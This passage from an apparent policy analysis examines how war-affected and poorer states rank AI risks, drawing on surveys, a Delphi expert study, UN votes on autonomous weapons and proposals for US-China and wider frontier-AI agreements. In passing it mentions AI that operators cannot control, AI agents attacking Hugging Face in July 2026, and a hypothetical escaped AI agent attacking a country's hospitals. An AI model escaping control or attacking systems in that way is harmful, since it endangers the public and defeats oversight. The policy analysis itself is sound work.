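G7 respondents ranked cyberattacks first and disinformation third among their worries. In the other four countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference*, people worried most about climate change, extreme weather and inequality, and ranked disinformation seventh and cyberattacks eighth. Richer publics therefore seem more worried about digital harm in general. The index can't show how war affects these worries because it includes no country like Ukraine or Sudan. The Conference also warns that people in China may not have felt free to answer honestly.

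### Fear of older catastrophes

In September 2026 the United Nations published a survey in which 1,300 people in 155 countries rated 28 global risks. The respondents work in government, business, civil society, academia and international organisations. There were only about eight per country, too few to compare countries, but allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News report, gives some results for the survey's seven regions.

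AI entered the top ten risks in Europe and North America, and worry about it grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa, Central and Southern Asia, and Oceania, weapons of mass destruction entered the top ten instead. Sub-Saharan Africa and Central and Southern Asia contain many of the world's wars and several nuclear-armed or nuclear-threatened states. In the Forum's survey, Ukrainian executives ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons fifth, and Qatar was the only other country with them in its top five.

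People near a war therefore do rank some catastrophes high. This doesn't fit well with the idea that insecurity makes people attend only to harm already under way, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. War may make some disasters easier to imagine, particularly those an enemy could cause deliberately. Loss of control over AI would not be an enemy's deliberate act, and most people have never seen an example of it.

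Fear of war and fear of AI also rose together. Large-scale war climbed 16 places in the ranking between 2024 and 2026, the steepest rise of any risk. It is now among the top ten in every region, including Europe and North America, where AI also entered the top ten. Pandemics and biological threats fell out of the top ten everywhere, including sub-Saharan Africa. A lower rank does not necessarily mean people worry less about a risk, since when one risk rises, others have to fall. But the UN reports that the perceived importance of these biological risks fell more than that of any other risk, which it attributes to the six years that have passed since Covid-19.

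Respondents also judged how ready international institutions were for each risk. AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th out of 28 for readiness and cybersecurity breakdown 26th, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). A government official who believes nobody is prepared for AI risk may still rank other dangers higher, especially closer ones.

### Low worry, low awareness and hope

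A low ranking can also mean that people have heard little about AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in early 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. About half of adults in the United States, Japan, Germany and France had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Most Kenyans therefore had little basis for an opinion about losing control of frontier models. Kenyan executives, who presumably follow technology more closely, put AI among their top five risks.

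Surveys that force a choice hide how many people have no view on AI. In 2021 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, asked about 125,000 people in 121 countries for its World Risk Poll whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. About 39% chose help and 28% chose harm. The remaining third gave neither answer, so reporting only the 28% would count people who had no view as people without fear.

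Survey results on fear of AI depend partly on whether people are asked about fear and hope separately. Ipsos, a French polling company, asks people whether products that use AI make them nervous and, in a separate question, whether those products make them excited, so a person can agree with both. Across 30 countries in 2025, about half agreed with each statement. Pew instead asked whether people were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. A farmer who badly fears AI but hopes even more for what it could do for her children's schooling would count as "more excited", and the headline figure would not show her fear.

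People in poorer countries tend to report more hope about AI than people in richer ones. In a 2025 study of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. This fits the argument that AI would help more where doctors and teachers are scarce. But in poorer countries, online surveys like this one and Ipsos's reach mostly connected, educated and urban people, who are the most likely to benefit from AI. A villager in eastern Congo might be less hopeful about AI, or might never have heard of it.

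### Whether anyone asks about catastrophe

None of the international surveys of executives or the public described here has a separate question about losing control of AI. The Forum and the Munich Security Conference each use one broad item for AI. The 2024 *UN Global Risk Report* grouped AI with other technologies under "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies" but listed "Technology-Driven Power Concentration" separately, so it at least isolated one kind of catastrophic risk.

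Pollsters in the states that build frontier AI ask about fear of AI more directly. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Pollsters haven't asked the same question in Nigeria or Yemen, so researchers can't tell whether people there are less afraid.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew well, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

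If governments and companies carried on as before, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The nearest category to loss of control, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, came out at about 17%. With affordable precautions it fell to 9%, while five risks stayed above 10%:

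- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

Two of these, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, are among the complaints that delegations from poorer countries raise most often.

The estimates are probably somewhat high. Experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and those who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Panellists may also have had different thresholds in mind, and a loss of $100 billion is much easier to reach than a million deaths.

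The panel reveals very little about insecure countries. Of the 211 experts whose region the researchers recorded, 91 lived in North America, 76 in Europe, 17 in Asia, 15 in Oceania, six in the Middle East, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, two in Africa, and one elsewhere. The researchers didn't report results by region. They published their data, so someone could compare North Americans with Europeans, but two people can't represent Africa. Because participants rated only risks they knew well, some risks may have no ratings from anyone in Africa.

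Region is a poor guide to insecurity. Dmytro Chumachenko, one of the study's contributing authors, would count as European, but he works at a university in Kharkiv, a Ukrainian city under regular Russian attack.

The experts rated vulnerability by role and industry, not by country. They thought that users and members of the public were the most exposed and that governments and developers of general-purpose AI were the most responsible. Supporters of the exposure view make a similar argument about countries, in which poorer states are the most exposed, but the study can't be used to test it.

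### What a national average hides

In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Both countries have leading AI companies, but South Korea has a nuclear-armed enemy about 50 kilometres from its capital. The gap is consistent with the crowding-out view, that fear of war leaves people less worried about AI, but does not prove it.

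That conclusion would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds for the individuals in them. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had settled in states where literacy was already high.

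The AI figures could hide a similar reversal. Suppose, with invented shares, that half of South Koreans fear an attack and that 20% of them are mostly concerned about AI, against 12% of the others. The national figure is then

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 12% = 16%

Suppose also that one American in ten fears an attack, and that 59% of that group are mostly concerned about AI, against 49% of the rest. That gives

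0.1 × 59% + 0.9 × 49% = 50%

Both totals match Pew's. In each country, people who fear war are more worried about AI, although the country under greater threat is less worried overall. Real data might equally show the opposite, since the national totals are compatible with either pattern. Determining which is true would require each person's answers to both questions.

Something other than the military threat could explain the gap between the two countries. South Koreans have seen electronics make their country rich within a lifetime, while Americans have spent years arguing about what technology companies do to children and elections. Unlike the two publics, executives in the two countries gave nearly the same answer, ranking AI fourth in the United States and fifth in South Korea.

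Similarly, the results from the eight conflict countries without AI in their top five don't show that a trader in Maiduguri, the city where Boko Haram began, thinks less about AI than a banker in Lagos does.

### Whether governments follow their publics

Public opinion surveys, however accurate, can show how a government ranks AI risks only if governments act on what people fear, and there is little evidence that they do. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, yet their government's AI plan is mainly about deregulation and exports. South Koreans are among the least worried people in Pew's survey, but their president told the Security Council that AI might turn on its keepers like a tiger.

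Surveys of executives are no better a guide to government policy. Executives in Norway and Finland did not rank AI among the top five risks in 2025, yet a year later the two countries' leaders were calling for control of frontier AI. Officials, scientists and the incidents of that summer seem to have prompted those calls. Viet Nam is a possible counterexample. Its executives ranked AI first in early 2025, and its parliament passed a broad AI law that December, although the government had already been drafting the law and also wanted it to attract investment.

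The comparison is slightly larger for African countries, because ten of the thirteen whose strategies Iluobe and Selvan rated also took part in the Forum's survey. In Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya, executives put AI in their top five risks, and all three strategies have a medium-high rating for safety. In Egypt, Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia and Senegal, AI was outside the top five, and the strategies have low safety ratings. Governments and business leaders seem to share their worries in these seven countries, but Nigeria and Morocco, whose strategies have the highest ratings, don't fit this pattern, and neither does South Africa.

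Executives' worry is also unlikely to have shaped the strategies, because Rwanda's government adopted its AI policy in 2023, two years before the survey. An active local technology industry or public debate about AI could make executives worry and also give officials the knowledge to write about safety.

The public has even less influence where rulers do not depend on its votes. A government fighting for territory may listen more to its army, its creditors or the foreign state that supplies its weapons than to its public. In such a country, a poll could accurately measure what people fear from AI but be almost useless for predicting how their ambassador will vote.

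### The survey that would settle the matter

Researchers would need to ask the same people about insecurity and about AI, in countries from all four groups. They should interview people face to face, because online panels miss most people in the poorest states. Afrobarometer, an African research network, already interviews 1,200 or 2,400 adults in each of several dozen countries and asks them to name their country's most important problems in their own words. Adding a few questions to its survey, and asking matching ones in Ukraine, Pakistan, South Korea, Norway and the United States, would cost far less than a new survey.

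Interviewers would first ask respondents how much they had heard about AI, then read everyone a short description of it. They would ask separately about fraud and false information, AI that helps someone make a weapon, and AI that people can't stop. Respondents would rate how likely each was within ten years and how bad it would be. Ratings are better than rankings here because respondents can rate every danger as serious, whereas in a ranking they have to put some at the bottom. A separate question would ask about their hopes for AI. Respondents would also say whether they had gone without food or seen fighting in the past year.

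Researchers would need only about 350 people in each of the two groups they compare to detect a difference between 30% and 40% fearing loss of control, or somewhat more if interviewers visit people in clusters. In Nigeria, a national sample of 2,400 would include enough people who had lived through violence, but in Ghana it might not.

If Nigerians who had recently seen fighting feared an AI catastrophe less than equally informed Nigerians who had not, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. If they feared it more, that would be the first solid evidence from public opinion for the exposure view. The builder view would look stronger if people's own circumstances made little difference but Americans and South Koreans were far more worried than Norwegians who had heard similar things about AI.

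The public doesn't set policy, so researchers should ask officials who handle technology, defence and health the same questions, and promise them anonymity. They could also ask what the officials' governments would give up to reduce each risk. In a country at war, few officials would agree to take part, and their superiors might forbid it. Even 30 frank answers from each of a dozen ministries would show more about how governments rank AI risks than another poll of executives.

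The Forum, the Munich Security Conference and the Delphi researchers all finished collecting answers before agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the Forum keeps to its usual schedule, the executives' answers in its next report will also predate the attack.

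## How war changes what governments want from AI

Surveys and speeches show what people fear from AI, but a government at war must also decide what AI can do for its army. It may rank military advantage above both near-term harm and catastrophic risk. The crowding-out view partly accounts for this, since it implies that a threatened state with an AI industry will put military needs first. But threatened states disagree about AI weapons. In 2025 Poland's president called AI a shield, while Pakistan's defence minister wanted to ban some of its uses.

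Insecure countries and the states that build frontier AI disagree most over autonomous weapons, which the UN defines as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

### Ukraine wants both the weapons and the rules

Ukraine has about a quarter of Russia's population and uses drones partly to make up for a shortage of soldiers. A pilot steers a typical attack drone by radio while watching its camera feed, and Russian jammers often cut the link just before the drone arrives. Ukrainian engineers have responded by adding a small computer to the drone. The pilot marks the target on a screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone in without the link. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated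 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

A ban on weapons that select their own targets would not cover these drones, because a person still chooses the target. It would cover fully autonomous killer drones, which Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, described to the Associated Press in January 2023 as "a logical and inevitable next step". His ministry published the white paper on regulating AI the following year, and he became defence minister in January 2026. The white paper is modelled on the EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems.

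Yet in September 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked the UN General Assembly for global rules on AI in weapons, and said they were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a government might want both the weapons and the rules. Suppose Ukraine launches 1,000 drones a day and Russia 2,000, and that 15% hit without guidance and 75% with it.

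| Who uses the guidance | Ukrainian hits | Russian hits | Russian hits for each Ukrainian hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 750 | 1,500 | 2 |
| Neither | 150 | 300 | 2 |
| Only Russia | 150 | 1,500 | 10 |
| Only Ukraine | 750 | 300 | 0.4 |

If both sides gave up the technology, the balance between them would stay the same and four-fifths of the hits would disappear. But Ukraine would probably lose the war if it alone gave the technology up, as it would under a rule that Russia rejected or secretly broke. Cheating would be easy because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Ukraine can therefore fear autonomous weapons and still build them. Its military budget would look the same if it did not fear them, so spending is a poor guide to how a country at war ranks this risk.

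### Israel and South Korea

Israel and South Korea both face serious threats and have advanced AI industries, but only Israel has opposed international texts on military AI.

Israel has used AI to help choose targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Israel also exports munitions that find some of their own targets.

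The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Israel abstained that year, less than a month after Hamas attacked it. It first voted against a text in 2025, when the United States also did so for the first time. The timing suggests that American opposition made it easier for Israel to vote no. If the war had caused the change, Israel would probably have opposed the 2023 or 2024 text.

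South Korea, by contrast, has sponsored a UN resolution on military AI with the Netherlands since 2024. In the committee debate, the Dutch delegate called the approach gradual and said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The 2025 version asked for three days of informal talks in Geneva, which would not stop South Korea from developing anything.

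South Korea also wants the weapons. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, because it has so few young men. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, its defence minister compared Ukraine's AI-equipped drones to David's slingshot. But South Korea is not fighting a war, so it can spend years discussing principles without giving up anything its soldiers use today. It can also rely on American forces if the principles fail.

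### States that expect to be the target

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. That September, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions and "dual-capable" cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear or ordinary warheads, against another. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025) reports him as saying that AI makes wars "more politically and operationally feasible" and leaves less time for diplomacy. He wanted states to prohibit AI applications that lack meaningful human control.

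Pakistan held this position before the fighting. In 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, while American drones were striking its north-west. It also has less to lose from limits than India, which spends about eight times as much on its armed forces. In November 2026 Pakistan and Belarus put forward a UN text on regional control of conventional arms. It passed in committee by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel against, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Pakistan uses drones itself, and India accused it of sending hundreds across the border in May 2025.

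Yemen's government faces an opponent that would not sign a treaty. Aidarous al-Zubaidi, then its vice-president, told the same Council debate that the Houthis, the armed movement that holds Yemen's capital, had used advanced technology against ships in the Red Sea. He warned that if such technology reached terrorists, the escalation might become impossible to control (United Nations). Al-Zubaidi also led a separatist movement with its own forces, so the line between a state and an armed group was blurred even within his own government.

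A treaty between states would not bind the Houthis, but it could restrict the states that arm them. Yemen's government therefore has a reason to support limits on supplying weapons, even if it doesn't want to limit its own. Al-Zubaidi offered to share Yemen's experience and asked for cooperation, which is also a way for a weak government to ask for help.

Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, described AI mainly as a defence. He told the Council that Poland had recorded over 100,000 confirmed incidents in 2024 from attacks by hostile countries, "mainly Russia", and that "AI can be our shield on this new cyberbattlefield." About two weeks earlier, Russian drones had entered Polish airspace. Poland abstained on the 2025 UN text on autonomous weapons, although rules on those weapons would not affect software that protects computer networks.

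Attitudes to an older weapon, the anti-personnel landmine, have changed in a similar way. In explaining its vote on a 2025 text about the treaty banning these mines, Poland said that Russia's war close to its borders had profoundly changed its security. By February 2026 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states had left the treaty. Norway, whose border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, stayed in.

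Military threat led Finland to give up a limit on landmines, which it might need on its border. Finland still joined Norway's appeal for control of frontier AI, and it neither opposed nor abstained on the 2025 text on autonomous weapons. A threatened government may therefore resist limits on weapons it expects to use and still worry about other kinds of catastrophe.

### How states at war vote

The UN votes allow a broader comparison because almost every government takes part. In the table, the 2023 results come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the 2024 results come from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The 2025 results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2026 result comes from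 Løvold's (2026) *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The last column identifies opponents on the World Bank's conflict list, which includes 20 UN members.

| Subject and date | For, against, abstaining | Voted against | Opponents on the conflict list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 (committee) | 164, 5, 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | Mali, Niger |
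| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | None |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Central African Republic |
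| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee) | 163, 5, 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |

None of the 20 states on the conflict list, which include Ukraine, Somalia, Yemen and DR Congo, voted against the 2025 texts on autonomous weapons and military AI or abstained on them, although some may not have voted at all. This does not show that war makes governments keener on limits, because so few countries opposed the autonomous weapons text or abstained on it that 20 members picked at random would include none of them about one time in four. It does count against the idea that war generally makes governments hostile to limits.

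The conflict list leaves out Israel and Russia, which were both fighting in 2025. Most opponents of the text on autonomous weapons had recently used force outside their own borders. Russia was occupying part of Ukraine, and North Korean soldiers had fought for Russia. Israel had struck several neighbours, the United States had bombed Iran, and Burundi had troops in eastern DR Congo. Most states on the conflict list have fighting within their own borders. The pattern is loose, though, because UN experts say that Rwandan troops have also fought in eastern DR Congo, and Rwanda did not oppose the text.

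Alliances explain several of the exceptions. In 2023 Mali and Niger voted against the text, and Syria, also on the conflict list, abstained. Russian forces supported the governments of Mali and Syria, and Niger's new military rulers were moving closer to Moscow. By 2025 Assad had fallen in Syria, and none of the three opposed the text or abstained. American allies have had more freedom. In 2025 the United States voted no, but Poland abstained and South Korea neither opposed the text nor abstained.

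Governments also give different reasons. Russia's delegate told the committee in November 2025 that exaggerating the risks of AI was unacceptable and that using it in weapons could reduce errors. Iran, which Israel and the United States had bombed that June, said that a few countries must not monopolise new technology, and it abstained in the vote on military AI. Its complaint resembles the fear of gatekeeping in civilian AI, but Iran wanted access to weapons.

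A government can also vote for a whole resolution despite doubts about parts of it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* records that 15 states abstained on one paragraph of the resolution on autonomous weapons, but only seven on the whole resolution. The resolutions are not binding, so a government at war gives up very little by voting yes.

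### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, several months before the first civilian AI summit, at Bletchley Park. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Hague summit's call for responsible use. Israel attended but did not endorse it. The organisers had not invited Russia, and Ukraine did not attend.

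In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". It touched on catastrophic risk by asking governments to stop AI from helping terrorists and others obtain weapons of mass destruction. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, according to Reuters. The United States and China declined, while Ukraine, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and Germany signed.

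Ukraine accepted principles for military AI during a war, while the two frontier states refused them. The principles are voluntary, and endorsing them aligns Ukraine with the European governments that supply its weapons. Russia objects to the summits themselves. Its delegate complained in 2025 that they were not inclusive and that the UN resolution built on them promoted an exclusively Western approach.

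### The Geneva decision of November 2026

A binding treaty would be a harder test of what governments want. The most likely place to write one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through added protocols, the latest from 2003. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, then proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in 2027.

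The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The conference opened with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes as Russian stalling. It ended early on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

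Delegates settled for a weaker mandate, under which a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

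Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). During the conference, the coalition recorded 98 states that supported a treaty or were open to negotiating one.

The governments that resisted limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva have large arms industries and expect to be ahead in these weapons, or at least not far behind. The seven that pushed hardest for limits are unlikely to fight a war with another state. Four of them (Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico) also led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty. Insecure states supply many of the votes for limits but seldom lead the drafting, which takes lawyers and weeks of meetings. This pattern fits better with insecure governments lacking spare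 staff than with their being unconcerned.

### Near-term harm or a step towards catastrophe

For most of the states involved, autonomous weapons are a near-term harm. Somalia and Yemen fear attacks on their soldiers, ports and cities by groups already attacking them. Acheson (2025) writes in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* that in the 2025 debates on high-tech warfare, most states mainly pleaded for an end to wars fought with existing weapons.

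Pakistan's case is different because it fears a nuclear war. In May 2025 it reported shooting down Israeli-made Harops, munitions that circle over an area until they find a radar to dive at. A country that loses its radars is less able to detect later attacks. If a fast missile then approaches, commanders can't tell whether its warhead is nuclear. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the army had 30 to 45 seconds to judge this when an Indian missile flew towards an air base near the capital. Software that recommends a response within those seconds might help commanders, or it might lead them to launch a nuclear weapon because of a false reading. Autonomous weapons therefore already harm Pakistan and also raise its risk of catastrophe.

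Ukraine falls between these cases. Drones kill its soldiers and civilians every day, but Zelensky also warned the UN General Assembly about drones carrying nuclear warheads. Israel's government has used AI mainly against opponents with weaker technology, so it has less reason to fear that its own systems will cause this kind of escalation.

The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command dealt with the catastrophic danger directly, yet it divided governments much more than the other texts did. It demanded human control of nuclear command systems. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the UN telling them how to run their arsenals. China, India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, did not vote against it.

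Diplomats use "human control" to mean different things in debates about weapons and about frontier AI. In a treaty on weapons, it means that a person decides whether to fire, while in debates about frontier AI it means that people don't lose control of a model. Asif's demand in 2025 was about the decision to fire. His government publicly took up the control of frontier AI only a year later, when France put it on the Security Council's agenda.

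## What international agreements on frontier AI would have to offer insecure states

No agreement on frontier AI yet depends on what Pakistan, Somalia or DR Congo decides. Whether a treaty should offer these countries anything depends first on whether it needs their participation.

### The case for a deal without them

The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so a rule that both enforced would cover almost everyone able to train a frontier model today. Two governments can also agree faster than the 193 members of the UN, and can privately share information that neither would disclose to the General Assembly.

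In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) dates the current round of talks between the two countries to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials thought the talks were in the US interest because they would give Washington some insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House did announce a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for serious incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify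 using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

An emergency hotline would be a modest start. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972.

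*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues for going further on a few subjects. It lists four dangers that worry officials in very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. The proposed deal would cover models trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations. Developers would test them before release and report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The threshold would need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

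The piece supports this approach with the history of civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where governments began with practical steps and added to them. But those agreements, though narrow in subject, had many members. Fifty-two states signed the 1944 convention on civil aviation, because an airliner that takes off in one country may crash in another.

### What a narrow deal would miss

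Wider membership in a treaty matters more when countries outside the two frontier states hold more of the world's computing power, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the danger from AI is spread among countries in proportion to their computing power, and a strict treaty halves it wherever it applies. If the two frontier states hold 90% of computing power, a strict treaty between them would remove 45% of the danger. An equally strict treaty covering every country would remove 50%, so the wider treaty would do better only if bargaining weakened it by less than a tenth. If the two states' share fell to 60%, the treaty between them would remove only 30%, and the wider treaty could lose two-fifths of its strictness and still match it.

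Developers who wanted to escape strict rules would look to move their computing power to countries with cheap electricity, good connections and a friendly government. Gulf states and India could offer all three. The threat of relocation is a reason for an agreement to include a dozen or so possible hosts, few of which are insecure.

Insecure states matter more once someone has built a dangerous model. Anyone who steals or downloads a model can run it far from where it was trained. In Myanmar, criminal groups already run large online fraud compounds in border areas outside government control. A similar group could use a more capable model for worse purposes, and American and Chinese inspectors would not detect this by visiting data centres in their own countries.

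An engineered epidemic could also start or first be detected in any country, and poorer states have used access to outbreaks as leverage before. In early 2007 Indonesia, where bird flu was killing people, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization. An Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians were unlikely to get. Four years later the organisation's members agreed that laboratories would keep sharing samples, while manufacturers would set aside vaccines and medicines for poorer countries and help pay for preparedness.

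Minerals give less leverage over AI than ministers suggest. DR Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, so it can disrupt a market. But its aim was to raise the price, and battery makers buy far more cobalt than chip makers do. A threat to withhold cobalt until OpenAI tested its models would mostly put pressure on car companies.

Votes matter only for some kinds of agreement. The United States and China set up their channel without needing anyone else's vote, but a worldwide ban on using AI to make biological weapons would need most governments to adopt it and pass laws to enforce it. The 134 developing countries that negotiate together could pass or defeat almost any resolution in the General Assembly.

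Legitimacy is harder to measure, but exclusion can make other governments less willing to cooperate. In November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Their aim of preventing unauthorized transfer and misuse is reasonable. But none of the ten is on the World Bank's conflict list, and a government outside the group could easily see the declaration as the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister had warned about two months earlier.

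### Matching the offer to the reason

What would persuade an insecure government to join depends on why it ranks catastrophic risk low.

If a state's officials are short of time, the treaty should ask little of them. A member might name one contact person, report incidents on a short form, and adopt a ready-made law against using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Other members could pay for two or three specialists in the ministry. They would spend most weeks on fraud and data breaches, which a minister already cares about, and would be available to respond if an AI agent broke into the power company.

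For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues consulted experts, who named low political priority and a lack of technical knowledge among the main barriers to preparing for AI's dangers. The experts thought the most feasible near-term cooperation was on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared lists of risks, because none of these requires states to reveal sensitive details or share computing power. The project's main cases were Latin American countries, where weak institutions are a more common problem than war.

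If a government fears being left behind, an agreement has to offer it access to AI. Companies or frontier states could provide computing time, training and capable models. In return, the recipient would protect the models from theft, keep records of their use and allow inspections. The difficulty is choosing models that are useful in a clinic or a tax office but of little help to someone making a pathogen.

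A government that feels exposed needs early warning, help after a disaster and a say in decisions. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months of the explosion, governments agreed on two conventions, one requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them and one on providing help. The channel between Washington and Beijing includes no such promise to a third country, even if an escaped AI agent were attacking that country's hospitals.

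An offer would be wasted if it misjudged what a government needs or wants. Computing power does little for a ministry that has no staff to use it and no reliable electricity. A government that mainly wants computing power will accept two foreign advisers but keep opposing the agreement's rules.

### Peaceful technology in the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known attempt to trade access to technology for restraint. Members without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and required members that could share it to do so, taking into account the needs of developing countries. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

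In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today, and nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have these weapons, because American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also discouraged them from building a bomb.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had less effect on governments that thought they needed nuclear weapons to survive. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Reactors would not have satisfied Pakistan once India, its larger neighbour, had nuclear weapons. Access to useful technology is therefore a poor substitute for security, and a government at war that wants AI for its army may have little interest in an offer of AI for its schools.

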